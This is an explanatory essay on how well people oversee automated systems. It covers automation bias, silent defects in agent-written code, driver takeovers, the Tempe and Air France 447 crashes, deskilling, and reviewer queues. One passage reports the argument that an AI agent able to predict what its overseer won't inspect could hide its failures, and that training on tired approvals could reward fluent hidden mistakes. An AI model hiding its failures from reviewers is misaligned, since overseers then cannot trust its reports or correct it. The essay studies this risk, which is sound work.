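Many participants may have drawn the wrong conclusion from these disagreements. Those who judged first became less confident in their initial answers, even though the answers were as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led people to question their own judgement instead of the AI. If so, truthfully telling people how well a system performed in testing can make it harder for them to notice when its performance drops.

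The experiment has several limits, most of which Schlicker and colleagues acknowledge. More than a third of participants were students, although experience made no difference to the results. Participants could not examine a patient or consult other information, as a physician normally would. They all went through the same rapid decline in the same order, so order may have affected the results, and the experiment did not test how people respond to reliability that fluctuates. The last set combined wrong verdicts with mismatched pictures, so their effects cannot be separated. A real malfunction might be subtler, and real physicians are often tired or short of time, so performance outside the laboratory could easily be worse. However, few hospitals would keep using a diagnostic AI after it had been wrong ten times in a row.

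People can also take longer to report a fault when a system starts out reliable. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, people were more likely to report failure the more reliability had fallen and the longer they had monitored the aid. But an aid that started at 90% reliability had to deteriorate further before people concluded that it was failing than one that started out less reliable, and this difference was still there after 100 cases.

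### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If people follow wrong advice because they see it before they have thought about the case, making them commit to an answer first should help. Psychologists call this kind of technique *cognitive forcing*. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that such techniques can reduce overreliance on AI, and Schlicker and colleagues expected them to help with heart sounds.

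Across the session, people who judged each recording before seeing the AI's verdict were about as accurate as those who saw the verdict first. In the last ten recordings, those who judged first scored 52%, compared with 65% for the other group. This is weak evidence that judging first does harm, because scores varied a great deal within each group of 24, and the gap of 12.5 percentage points has a standard error of about 7. But the result also makes it unlikely that judging first helped much when the AI had failed completely, which is when a human backstop most needs the help.

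Answering independently first helps people catch a system's errors only if they are willing to keep their answer. Participants who judged first had often reached the right answer and then gave it up. Seeing a supposedly more accurate system immediately contradict their answer may also make people less sure of their next one, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

Judging first also gave the researchers a measure of unaided performance, without which they could not have known that the AI was making people less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues think judging first may also help physicians keep their diagnostic skills, though it takes more time per case.

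### Two standards of success

Whether the participants succeeded depends on what they are compared with. Schlicker and colleagues propose that human oversight may count as successful if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or no worse than the person alone. An organisation needs the first comparison to decide whether to keep a person in place, and the second to decide whether to install the AI.

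When the AI was right 90% of the time, participants scored 81%, less than the AI alone. After the AI deteriorated, they outperformed it but did worse than people working unaided. In the last set, participants scored 58% and the AI scored zero, but switching the AI off would have been better still. Outperforming only the AI or only unaided people is therefore weak support for combining the two. Outperforming both comes close to what Gaube and colleagues call synergy.

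The same figures give a rough idea of how often a system has to break down before the person is worth having. Assume that the AI is either working normally and right 90% of the time, or completely broken and always wrong, and that people score 81.45% and 58.33% in the two situations. If q is the share of cases in which the AI is broken, the AI alone and the pair are equally accurate when:

0.90 × (1 − q) = 0.8145 × (1 − q) + 0.5833 × q

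This gives q = 0.13, so adding the person reduces the total number of errors only if the AI is broken in more than 13% of cases. The estimate treats all errors as equally serious. It also comes from a group with many beginners, and more skilled physicians would do better.

### Programmers who checked the wrong thing

Physicians in these experiments could do little except agree or disagree, whereas programmers can run the code they receive and look for faults. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks with a coding agent that wrote the code. The researchers had the agent produce two correct solutions, two that visibly failed a set of automatic checks, and two with a silent defect that passed the checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

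Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). They readily recognised the visible failures, but those were much easier to catch because the checks had already flagged them, a comment revealed the problem, and nobody could submit the work until the checks passed. The contrast therefore shows how much people depend on a signal, but it is little evidence of whether they could have found the same defect without one.

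Carelessness explains only a few of the misses. In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did more than the compulsory check, but many of these extra steps could not have revealed the defect. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work would not necessarily expose this error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

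Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got. In 40 of the 71 cases (56%), the participant examined a risk related to the task's requirements. Of these 40, 35 produced evidence that could expose the defect, 30 led the participant to recognise it, and 26 ended with a fix. Two more defects were fixed in other ways. The biggest loss came at the first step, deciding what to look for; participants succeeded at each later step about 86% to 88% of the time. Under the checking rule, a test that cannot reveal the error has a d of zero, so it takes time without preventing anything.

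But it does reassure the person who runs it. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed the defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator of whether they had caught the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference.

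After participants saw how their solutions to the first three tasks had performed, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They checked no more often than before, but their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better. Knowing that they had missed something may have helped, as may practice with the interface and the kind of task. Suspicion also seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. The latter figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people.

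The tasks were short and artificial, and detection depended heavily on the defect, ranging from 8% for one task to 75% for another. The 39% average is therefore a poor guide to how often programmers in general catch defects. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth much effort. Under the checking rule, making little effort is the right decision when L is small, and people might check code that handles real money more carefully.

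### Rejecting correct answers

Warnings about automation bias can lead people to make the opposite mistake of rejecting what a system provides. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls this tendency algorithmic aversion.

The first ten heart sounds show how much this can lower accuracy. The AI was right on nine of them, yet participants scored only 81%. They must have rejected between about 9% of its correct verdicts, if none of them caught its one error, and about 21%, if all of them did. In the earlier example of a system that errs in 1% of cases, wrongly overriding about 0.3% of correct outputs was enough to cancel the benefit of having a person.

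The checking rule can take account of this. If a checker wrongly rejects a share f of correct outputs, and each needless rejection costs K, a check is worth making when:

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × K

If a needless rejection costs $100 and the checker rejects 1% of correct outputs, the right-hand side rises from $2 to about $3 with the earlier figures. At one error in 1,000 cases, checking still saves slightly more than it costs. If the checker rejects 10% of correct outputs, the right-hand side rises to about $12, and checking pays only if the system errs more often than about once in 290 cases.

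People may also fail to benefit from a system that outperforms them. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources and 92% for the model alone. The physicians with GPT-4 thus met the standard of doing no worse than unaided people, but gained little from the model. Goh and colleagues suggest that some physicians dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or wrote poor prompts, but they did not test either explanation. Newer models are considerably stronger, so the gap between physicians and the model may now be larger.

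*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, provides the broadest evidence. It covers 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations fell short of that better performer in decision tasks, and did significantly better in creative tasks than in decision tasks. They tended to outperform both people and AI alone when people were better than the AI, and to fall short of the AI alone when the AI was better.

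A plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, whereas people who are worse than the AI often overrule it when it is right. If so, as AI improves, people and AI together will find it harder to beat the AI alone, unless people also get better at choosing when to intervene. Vinas and colleagues, however, cite the meta-analysis as evidence that people and AI together can outperform either alone. They did in some of the experiments, but not on average.

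The meta-analysis is a poor guide to how well people work as a fail-safe. It averages performance over whatever cases the experimenters chose, mostly with AI systems that made fairly frequent errors, while a fail-safe is meant for rare failures that may hardly affect such an average. A person who slightly reduces accuracy on thousands of routine cases could still be worth having if they catch one serious failure. The studies of wrong suggestions and missed cancers test more directly whether people catch such failures, and their results are discouraging.

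Some combinations of physicians and AI do work well in practice. In a Swedish breast screening trial of almost 106,000 women, radiologists who worked with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. According to Sánchez, the reading workload fell by 44%, with no increase in the number of cancers that came to light between screening rounds. In a colonoscopy trial, software that pointed out possible growths raised the share of patients in whom physicians found a precancerous growth from 40% to 55%. Sánchez suggests that AI helps more in such tasks because it directs attention to a particular spot that the physician can easily inspect, whereas checking a finished diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Both trials show that these physicians did better with AI than without it, but neither tested the AI alone, so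 they don't show how much the physicians improved on what the software would have done by itself.

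## Taking over: awareness, time and skill

A person who notices a fault and decides not to trust the system still has to take over its work. A driver who has been looking at a screen while the car steered has a few seconds to find out the car's speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and whether the next lane is free, all of which someone driving by hand would already know. The driver also has to work out which functions have failed, and then carry out a manoeuvre that may be harder than anything in months of ordinary driving.

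### Rebuilding situation awareness

*Situation awareness*, as the American engineer Mica Endsley defined it in 1988, means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. A person can perceive the facts correctly and still misunderstand them. Slides by SA Technologies, Endsley's company, give the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed while approaching Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have set a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees. At a normal approach speed, that descent is about four times as steep as they intended. They could read the number but apparently did not realise which unit the autopilot was using.

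Endsley and Esin Kiris studied this loss of awareness in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). People are *out of the loop* when they have stopped following what a system is doing. Participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists. Some made every decision themselves, some left them all to the program, and others shared the work with it in various ways. When the program failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to decide what to do.

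Participants who had relied on full automation could still report the basic facts of the situation, but they understood less of what the facts meant. Endsley and Kiris thought this was most likely because people had gone from actively working with the information to passively receiving it. If so, even an attentive supervisor may be poorly prepared to take over, because people understand a situation better when they have had to make decisions about it.

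In a follow-up experiment with 30 people, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber found that people recovered worse from failures when the computer had been carrying out the actions for them. But when the computer only chose between options, situation awareness was higher than when people made the choice themselves, perhaps because they had more attention to spare. The effect of automation therefore depends on which part of the work people give up as well as how much.

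### How long drivers take to respond

Researchers have measured takeovers most often in automated cars. In a typical experiment, a simulated car drives itself while the participant reads, talks or watches the road. The car then issues a *takeover request*, such as a chime, or a hazard appears without one. *Takeover time* is the time from the request or hazard to the driver's first action.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of takeover time with 4,556 participants. The average of the 520 mean takeover times was 2.72 seconds, but the means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Much of this range reflects how much time drivers had to take over. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown. People with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seats before they take the wheel, so a long takeover time can be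 a sign of care.

The table shows how much various conditions changed the mean when researchers compared them within the same study. The last column converts each difference into the distance travelled at 30 metres per second (67 mph).

| Condition | Change in takeover time | Distance at 67 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s | 40 m farther |
| Having had one's eyes closed | +1.19 s | 36 m farther |
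| Doing a visual task without holding anything | +0.29 s | 9 m farther |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s | 15 m farther |
| A takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s | 17 m less |
| A sound or vibration, compared with a visual request alone | −1.41 s | 42 m less |
| A second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s | 30 m less |

The results for closed eyes, traffic, and sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of holding a device also varies with the method of analysis. In a statistical model that accounts for other differences between the studies, holding a device adds only about 0.6 seconds in an urgent situation. It still has a larger effect than looking at a fixed screen, probably because drivers must put the device down and move their hands to the wheel.

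The effect of practice is more troubling for a human backstop, because participants took about a second longer on their first takeover than on their second. In 92 of the 129 studies, participants experienced more than one condition, and many had already taken over at least once. A driver whose car fails for the first time in years is like a participant facing the first takeover.

Average takeover times also don't show how slow the slowest drivers are. The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds in the meta-analysis describes differences between group averages, not between individuals. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and listed results for 28 experimental conditions. The standard deviations of individual drivers' times in these conditions ranged from 0.8 to 1.84 seconds. The distributions typically have a long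 tail of slow responses.

The tail of the distribution makes a large difference to safety. Suppose drivers need 3 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.3 seconds, and the car will reach the hazard in 7 seconds. If takeover times were normally distributed, about 1 driver in 1,000 would take longer than 7 seconds. If they followed a skewed (log-normal) distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, about 1 in 80 would. The real tail may be worse, because drivers who never respond have no takeover time and are missing from the averages. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues warn that their results cannot be used to predict crashes or set a safe time limit.

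Nearly all of these studies used simulators, where nobody can get hurt. Liang and colleagues calculate an average response time of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers on real roads, reported by four manufacturers. But these drivers were testing automated cars and their job was to expect trouble, so the average is weak evidence of how quickly a car owner would respond.

### A first movement is not yet safe control

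Researchers usually measure takeover time up to the moment the driver turns the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal by more than 10%. A startled driver can do either before knowing what is in the next lane. Several of the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed found that drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload reacted quickly but dangerously, braking or steering too hard, so a short takeover time in such cases is a warning sign.

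Liang and colleagues estimated how much more time drivers need by looking at ten studies that had recommended a *time budget*, the time between the takeover request and the point where the automation can no longer cope. Drivers in these studies took 2.65 seconds on average to respond, and the recommended budgets left them a further 6 seconds. At 74.7 mph, the speed of the Ford in San Antonio, a car travels 89 metres in 2.65 seconds and about 289 metres in 8.65 seconds.

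The 6-second figure summarizes researchers' recommendations, which were based on different standards, such as collisions, smooth driving or comfort. In eight of the ten studies, the recommended time budget was at least as long as the longest one tested, so it depended partly on which budgets the researchers tested. In one experiment in the review, drivers needed at least 4 seconds after their first action to keep collisions below the researchers' limit. The exact figure is uncertain, but drivers clearly need several more seconds after they first touch the wheel.

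When the time budget is very long, drivers may treat the takeover request as a false alarm because they can't yet see a reason for it. Liang and colleagues therefore recommend adjusting the time to the driver and the situation, which would require the car to predict how long each driver will need.

None of this helps when the car fails to detect its own error, because it then issues no takeover request and the driver has to notice the hazard unaided, possibly after their attention has declined. A quick takeover is less urgent if the car can stop safely by itself, but it will do so only if it detects the problem.

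### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo, had an experimental system designed to drive a mapped route without help. An employee in the driver's seat was supposed to monitor the system, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and cameras. The car was travelling at about 44 mph, or 20 metres per second. The distances in the table are estimates based on the car's recorded speeds.

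| Time before impact | Distance left | Classification of the pedestrian | Prediction or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 110 m | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 s | 102 m | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 s | 82 m | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 74 to 52 m | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Stationary or moving along the next lane |
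| 2.6 s | 50 m | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | 28 m | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | 22 m | Bicycle | In the car's path; car suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 s | 4 m | Bicycle | Alert sounds; car plans to slow gradually |

The sensors had detected the woman in plenty of time, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it also discarded the record of her earlier positions. Without that record it had no movement from which to predict her path, so it treated her as stationary or assumed that she would travel along her lane like other traffic. It never predicted that she would cross the road, despite five seconds of data that showed her walking steadily across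 it.

When the software finally detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause sudden manoeuvres. During the delay, the software was supposed to verify the hazard while the operator took over, but it did not alert her to do so. The car covered about 19 metres in that second. Afterwards the system still did not brake hard, because it was designed to do so only if it could avoid a collision entirely, not to make one less severe.

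With the hardest braking that police thought possible on that road, the car would have needed about 21 metres to stop, and it had about 22 when it detected the emergency. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit the woman, but at well below 39 mph.

The operator looked down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving. According to the phone's records, it was streaming a television show. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the car hit the woman, and back at the road about 1 second before, when the car was about 18 metres from the woman. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction during the last 19 minutes.

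Earlier in the trip, the operator had taken control 3 seconds after the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging, which was close to the average in simulator studies. If the operator had responded as quickly to an alert when the system first detected the woman, the car would still have been about 50 metres away from her, more than twice the distance it needed to stop. But the software had not yet identified the woman as a hazard, and an alert for every object it could not classify would have produced a great many false alarms. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, when an alert would have been too late for an operator who needed 3 seconds to respond.

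The test's safety therefore depended on the operator watching the road continuously. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and it named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause. It also described looking away for long periods as a typical effect of automation complacency. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's test cars had travelled it about 50,000 times.

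The investigators also criticised several of Uber's decisions. Uber had removed the second person from each car, which left the remaining operator with more to do and nobody to notice if she was distracted. It recorded operators on camera but rarely reviewed the footage. Its system also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking while the car was driving itself. Uber and Volvo considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands.

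Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. Its emergency braking avoided a collision in 17 of them and reduced the speed at impact to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation came from the manufacturer and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but it suggests that an ordinary automatic brake would have been much better than the distracted operator at preventing or softening the crash. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's systems available during automated driving, put a second operator back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

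Prosecutors said in 2019 that they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### Which flying skills fade

The Tempe operator only had to brake, which almost any driver can do. In other jobs, the person who takes over needs skills that automation has made unnecessary in daily work. Bainbridge predicted in 1983 that these skills would fade, and some of the best evidence on which ones do comes from aviation.

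Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots were still reasonably good at scanning the instruments and controlling the aircraft by hand, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Without the moving map or the flight computer, many struggled to keep track of the aircraft's position, decide on the next navigational step or recognise instrument failures.

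Pilots who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight while the automation was on tended to do worse on these mental tasks. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep such skills if they stay mentally involved in supervising the automation. They can't establish this, because they studied a small group at one point in time and some pilots may always have been both less attentive and less skilled. They also didn't measure the same pilots' skills before the pilots began to rely on automation, so the evidence of how much skill was lost is only indirect.

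A pilot who would have difficulty diagnosing a fault may still pass a test of holding a heading and landing by hand. Yet a person serving as a backstop usually has to diagnose the fault before doing anything else.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, the trouble began when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The measurements became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected.

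The captain was taking a scheduled rest, and two co-pilots were at the controls. The one flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. It then stalled, meaning that the air met the wings at too steep an angle to provide enough lift. The pilots could have recovered by lowering the nose, but mostly kept it raised. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but he did not identify the stall either. The aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection.

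The original fault was minor in comparison. Valid airspeed readings returned after about a minute, and the procedure for unreliable airspeed is essentially to set a suitable pitch and engine thrust while investigating. The crew noticed the disconnection immediately and soon recognised they had lost their speed indications. But they did not follow the procedure, and the BEA concluded that they probably never understood they were dealing with a simple loss of airspeed information.

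Several of the signals the crew received were confusing. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never mentioned a stall. When the measured speed later fell below 60 knots, the software treated the data as invalid and the warning stopped. It started again when the pilot lowered the nose, so the right action seemed to make things worse. At times, guidance bars on the display also indicated that he should pull the nose up, and no instrument directly showed the angle of the wings to the oncoming air.

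The co-pilots had received no high-altitude training in manual flying or in the unreliable-airspeed procedure. At that height, an aircraft responds differently and has a narrower range of safe speeds. The accident is therefore weak evidence that automation had eroded a skill they once had, and better evidence that it let them fly for years without needing to learn it.

The BEA studied 13 earlier flights on which an A330 or the closely related A340 had also lost reliable airspeed readings. All of them ended safely, although many of the crews had not followed the procedure either. Surprise, misleading cues and lack of practice made failure more likely, but we can't tell from one accident how much each contributed.

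### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The most widely discussed evidence that people lose skills after working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a physician examines the bowel with a camera and AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the software's introduction. The main measure was the share of patients in whom physicians found at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer.

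| Examinations | Patients | Patients with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate at which physicians found adenomas in examinations without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Each of the 19 physicians had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If working with AI caused the whole drop, physicians working without the software missed adenomas in roughly one in five patients in whom they would previously have found them.

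But the study was observational, and other things changed during those months. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382. Busier and more tired physicians might find fewer adenomas with or without AI. He also doubted that experienced physicians could lose so much skill within three months. The researchers adjusted for known factors such as age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways.

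The results with AI are another reason for caution. Randomised trials have generally found that such software helps physicians find more adenomas, but here the detection rate with AI was lower than the rate without it three months earlier. Fewer adenomas among the later patients or overwork among the physicians would explain this. Loss of skill could also explain it, but only if it were large enough to cancel the software's usual benefit.

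Even if AI caused the decline, the physicians may still have been able to recognise adenomas. They may have grown used to waiting for a mark on the screen and searched less actively when the software was off. In that case, a reminder or a few unassisted sessions might restore their performance. To distinguish this from a loss of skill, researchers would need to randomly assign physicians to work with or without AI for several months and then test them all on the same recordings.

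Fournel, Feragen and Tolsgaard (2026), in *Risks of automation in medicine*, expect clinicians to lose any skill they stop practising, perhaps without noticing. They rely largely on comparisons with pilots, satellite navigation and digital memory aids. They also cite a survey of more than 600 people in which AI use and critical thinking scores had a strong negative correlation (−0.68), but the survey can't show whether AI weakened people's thinking or whether people who dislike demanding thought use AI more. They add that some of the "time-consuming" tasks developers want to automate may be how clinicians learn their skills.

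### Learning with AI

Learning is easier to study in controlled experiments than the slow loss of an established skill. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, working at Anthropic, asked 52 mostly junior programmers to write two short pieces of code with a Python library they had never used. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. Afterwards everyone took a quiz on the library without AI.

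The group with AI scored 50% on average, and the group without it scored 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors, the skill a person needs most when reviewing an AI's code. One likely reason is that people who wrote the code by hand ran into more errors and had to resolve them. The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

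Participants who asked the assistant for explanations or asked it conceptual questions tended to score well on the quiz, while those who handed it the whole task scored poorly. But participants chose their own approach, so the better scorers may have been more interested in learning. The quiz also came right after a short task, so it is unclear whether the gap would persist over months of work.

Hamsa Bastani led an earlier experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students that found a similar result in mathematics. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems than students without it, but later scored 17% lower on an exam without AI. A version of the tool that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. Automation can also speed up learning. Fournel and colleagues cite a study in which trainees in prenatal ultrasound needed fewer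 rounds of training to meet the required standard when they had an automated support system.

These results come from people who had not yet mastered the task, so they do not show that experienced programmers forget how to find errors. But they support Bainbridge's concern that the next generation of operators would lack the previous generation's skills.

### Does overseeing AI wear people down?

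Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people who supervise AI agents gradually lose the skills they need to supervise. Someone who approves an agent's work has fewer chances to look for evidence, compare explanations or solve a problem from scratch. As these habits weaken, the reviewer relies more on shortcuts, such as accepting code because it passed its tests. Intervening then becomes harder, which gives the reviewer another reason to leave the work to the agent.

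They also describe how poor oversight could affect the AI itself. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate models. If tired reviewers approve whatever is fluent and confident, training may reinforce such output even when it contains hidden mistakes, which would make the next version harder to review. An agent that can predict what its overseer is unlikely to inspect could also hide its failures.

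*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper with no new data, and the evidence it cites supports some parts of its argument better than others.

There is good evidence that attention declines during a session, at least in monitoring tasks, and Anthropic's planted commands suggest that something similar happens when people approve an agent's actions. But this may be ordinary fatigue, and the vigilance experiments found that people can recover after a break. The experiments on learning support the claim that people learn less about a new task when they delegate it. The evidence on established skills comes mainly from studies like the one on colonoscopy, whose results could have other explanations.

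Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study that recorded lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The study did not test people supervising an agent, and the lower connectivity may only mean that the task took less effort, not that the writers' skills had weakened.

None of the cited studies follows people who oversee agents for months and compares them with similar people who do the work themselves. The little direct evidence that exists is inconclusive. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers who often used AI agents did about as well as those who didn't, but the frequent users may have been better programmers to begin with, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

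Mitchell and colleagues discuss the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes a series of actions, and the user has to follow and authorise each one as it happens. They also think that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. The tools do differ in this way, but people may still adapt. Users may learn which errors an agent tends to make and check for those, although each new version may make different ones.

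For now, the claim is a plausible hypothesis about long-term oversight, and the evidence for it is stronger for beginners than for experts. How much it matters in practice depends on how the harm arises. A tired reviewer needs a rest, and someone out of practice may need a few weeks of unassisted work. A reviewer who never learned to do the job would have to learn it first, and a takeover leaves no time for that.

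## Workload, authority and blame

An alert, skilled reviewer who rightly distrusts a system can still fail to stop its errors because of how the organisation has arranged the work. Managers decide how many cases each reviewer handles and what happens to those who often disagree with the system. They also influence who takes the blame when something goes wrong.

### More requests than reviewers

Suppose an organisation has 100 reviewers who each need three minutes per case. Each reviewer clears 20 cases an hour, so together they clear 2,000. If one event sends them 6,000 requests in an hour, 4,000 are still waiting when the hour ends, and the last to arrive waits two hours even if nothing else comes in. To keep up, the reviewers could spend only one minute on each case.

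Whether reviewers should rush depends on how much harm waiting does. Suppose 100 reviewers share 6,000 cases, 1% of which contain an error, and they catch 70% of errors when they spend three minutes on each case but only 30% when they spend one. At three minutes per case, they catch 42 of the 60 errors and finish in three hours, while at one minute they catch 18 and finish in an hour. The slower review is workable for expense claims, which can wait a few hours, but a car that stops in a junction until a reviewer responds blocks traffic.

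Queues also form on ordinary days. In the simplest model of a queue, cases reach a single reviewer at random and vary in length. If u is the share of the reviewer's time that cases take up, then:

average wait = average time per case × u / (1 − u)

If each case takes three minutes, the average wait is 3 minutes when the reviewer is busy 50% of the time, 27 minutes at 90% and 57 minutes at 95%. A large team that shares its cases has much shorter waits, because someone is usually free. But even a large team needs some spare capacity to answer promptly, and a manager looking for savings may mistake it for waste.

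Sharing cases works well only if the requests are independent. Suppose 3,000 driverless cars each ask for help once an hour on average. If they ask independently, the hourly total has a standard deviation of only about 55, and a team that can handle 3,200 requests an hour will almost never fall behind. But a snowstorm or a faulty software update can make half the fleet ask within minutes, even if demand was steady in every previous week. Edge cases often affect many machines at once, so demand for human help can peak when each case is also unusually hard.

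### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025), and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its driverless taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asks a remote employee to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. Cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

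Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Some signals had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal and replies slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and sped up its efforts to park the cars or recall them to its depots.

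The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and after over 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that number probably counts stops, not cars, since the filing's figures work out to about two stops per car.

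Waymo's filing does not give the number of requests or how long cars waited for a reply, so outsiders can't reconstruct the queue. The company's staffing level gives a rough idea of how easily one could form. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If all 70 had been free to help San Francisco and had needed 30 seconds per request, they could have answered 140 cars a minute. If all 829 cars had sent requests at the same moment, only 280 would have had an answer within two minutes, and the last would have waited about six minutes. The requests did not all arrive at once, but the agents also had other cities to serve.

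Emergency services also had to wait. City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one spent 53 minutes on hold. KQED reports that Waymo's roadside staff and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that first responders moved another two. A California law with a deadline of 1 July 2026 requires operators of driverless cars to let first responders reach a person by phone within 30 seconds.

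The cars that waited were doing what their designers intended. Stopping when in doubt is cautious for one car on a quiet street, but many cars stopping at once can block an ambulance. Fortune reported that Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of driverless cars, called the episode a failure of operational management rather than software. Waymo similarly explained that it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution in its early days and had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet.

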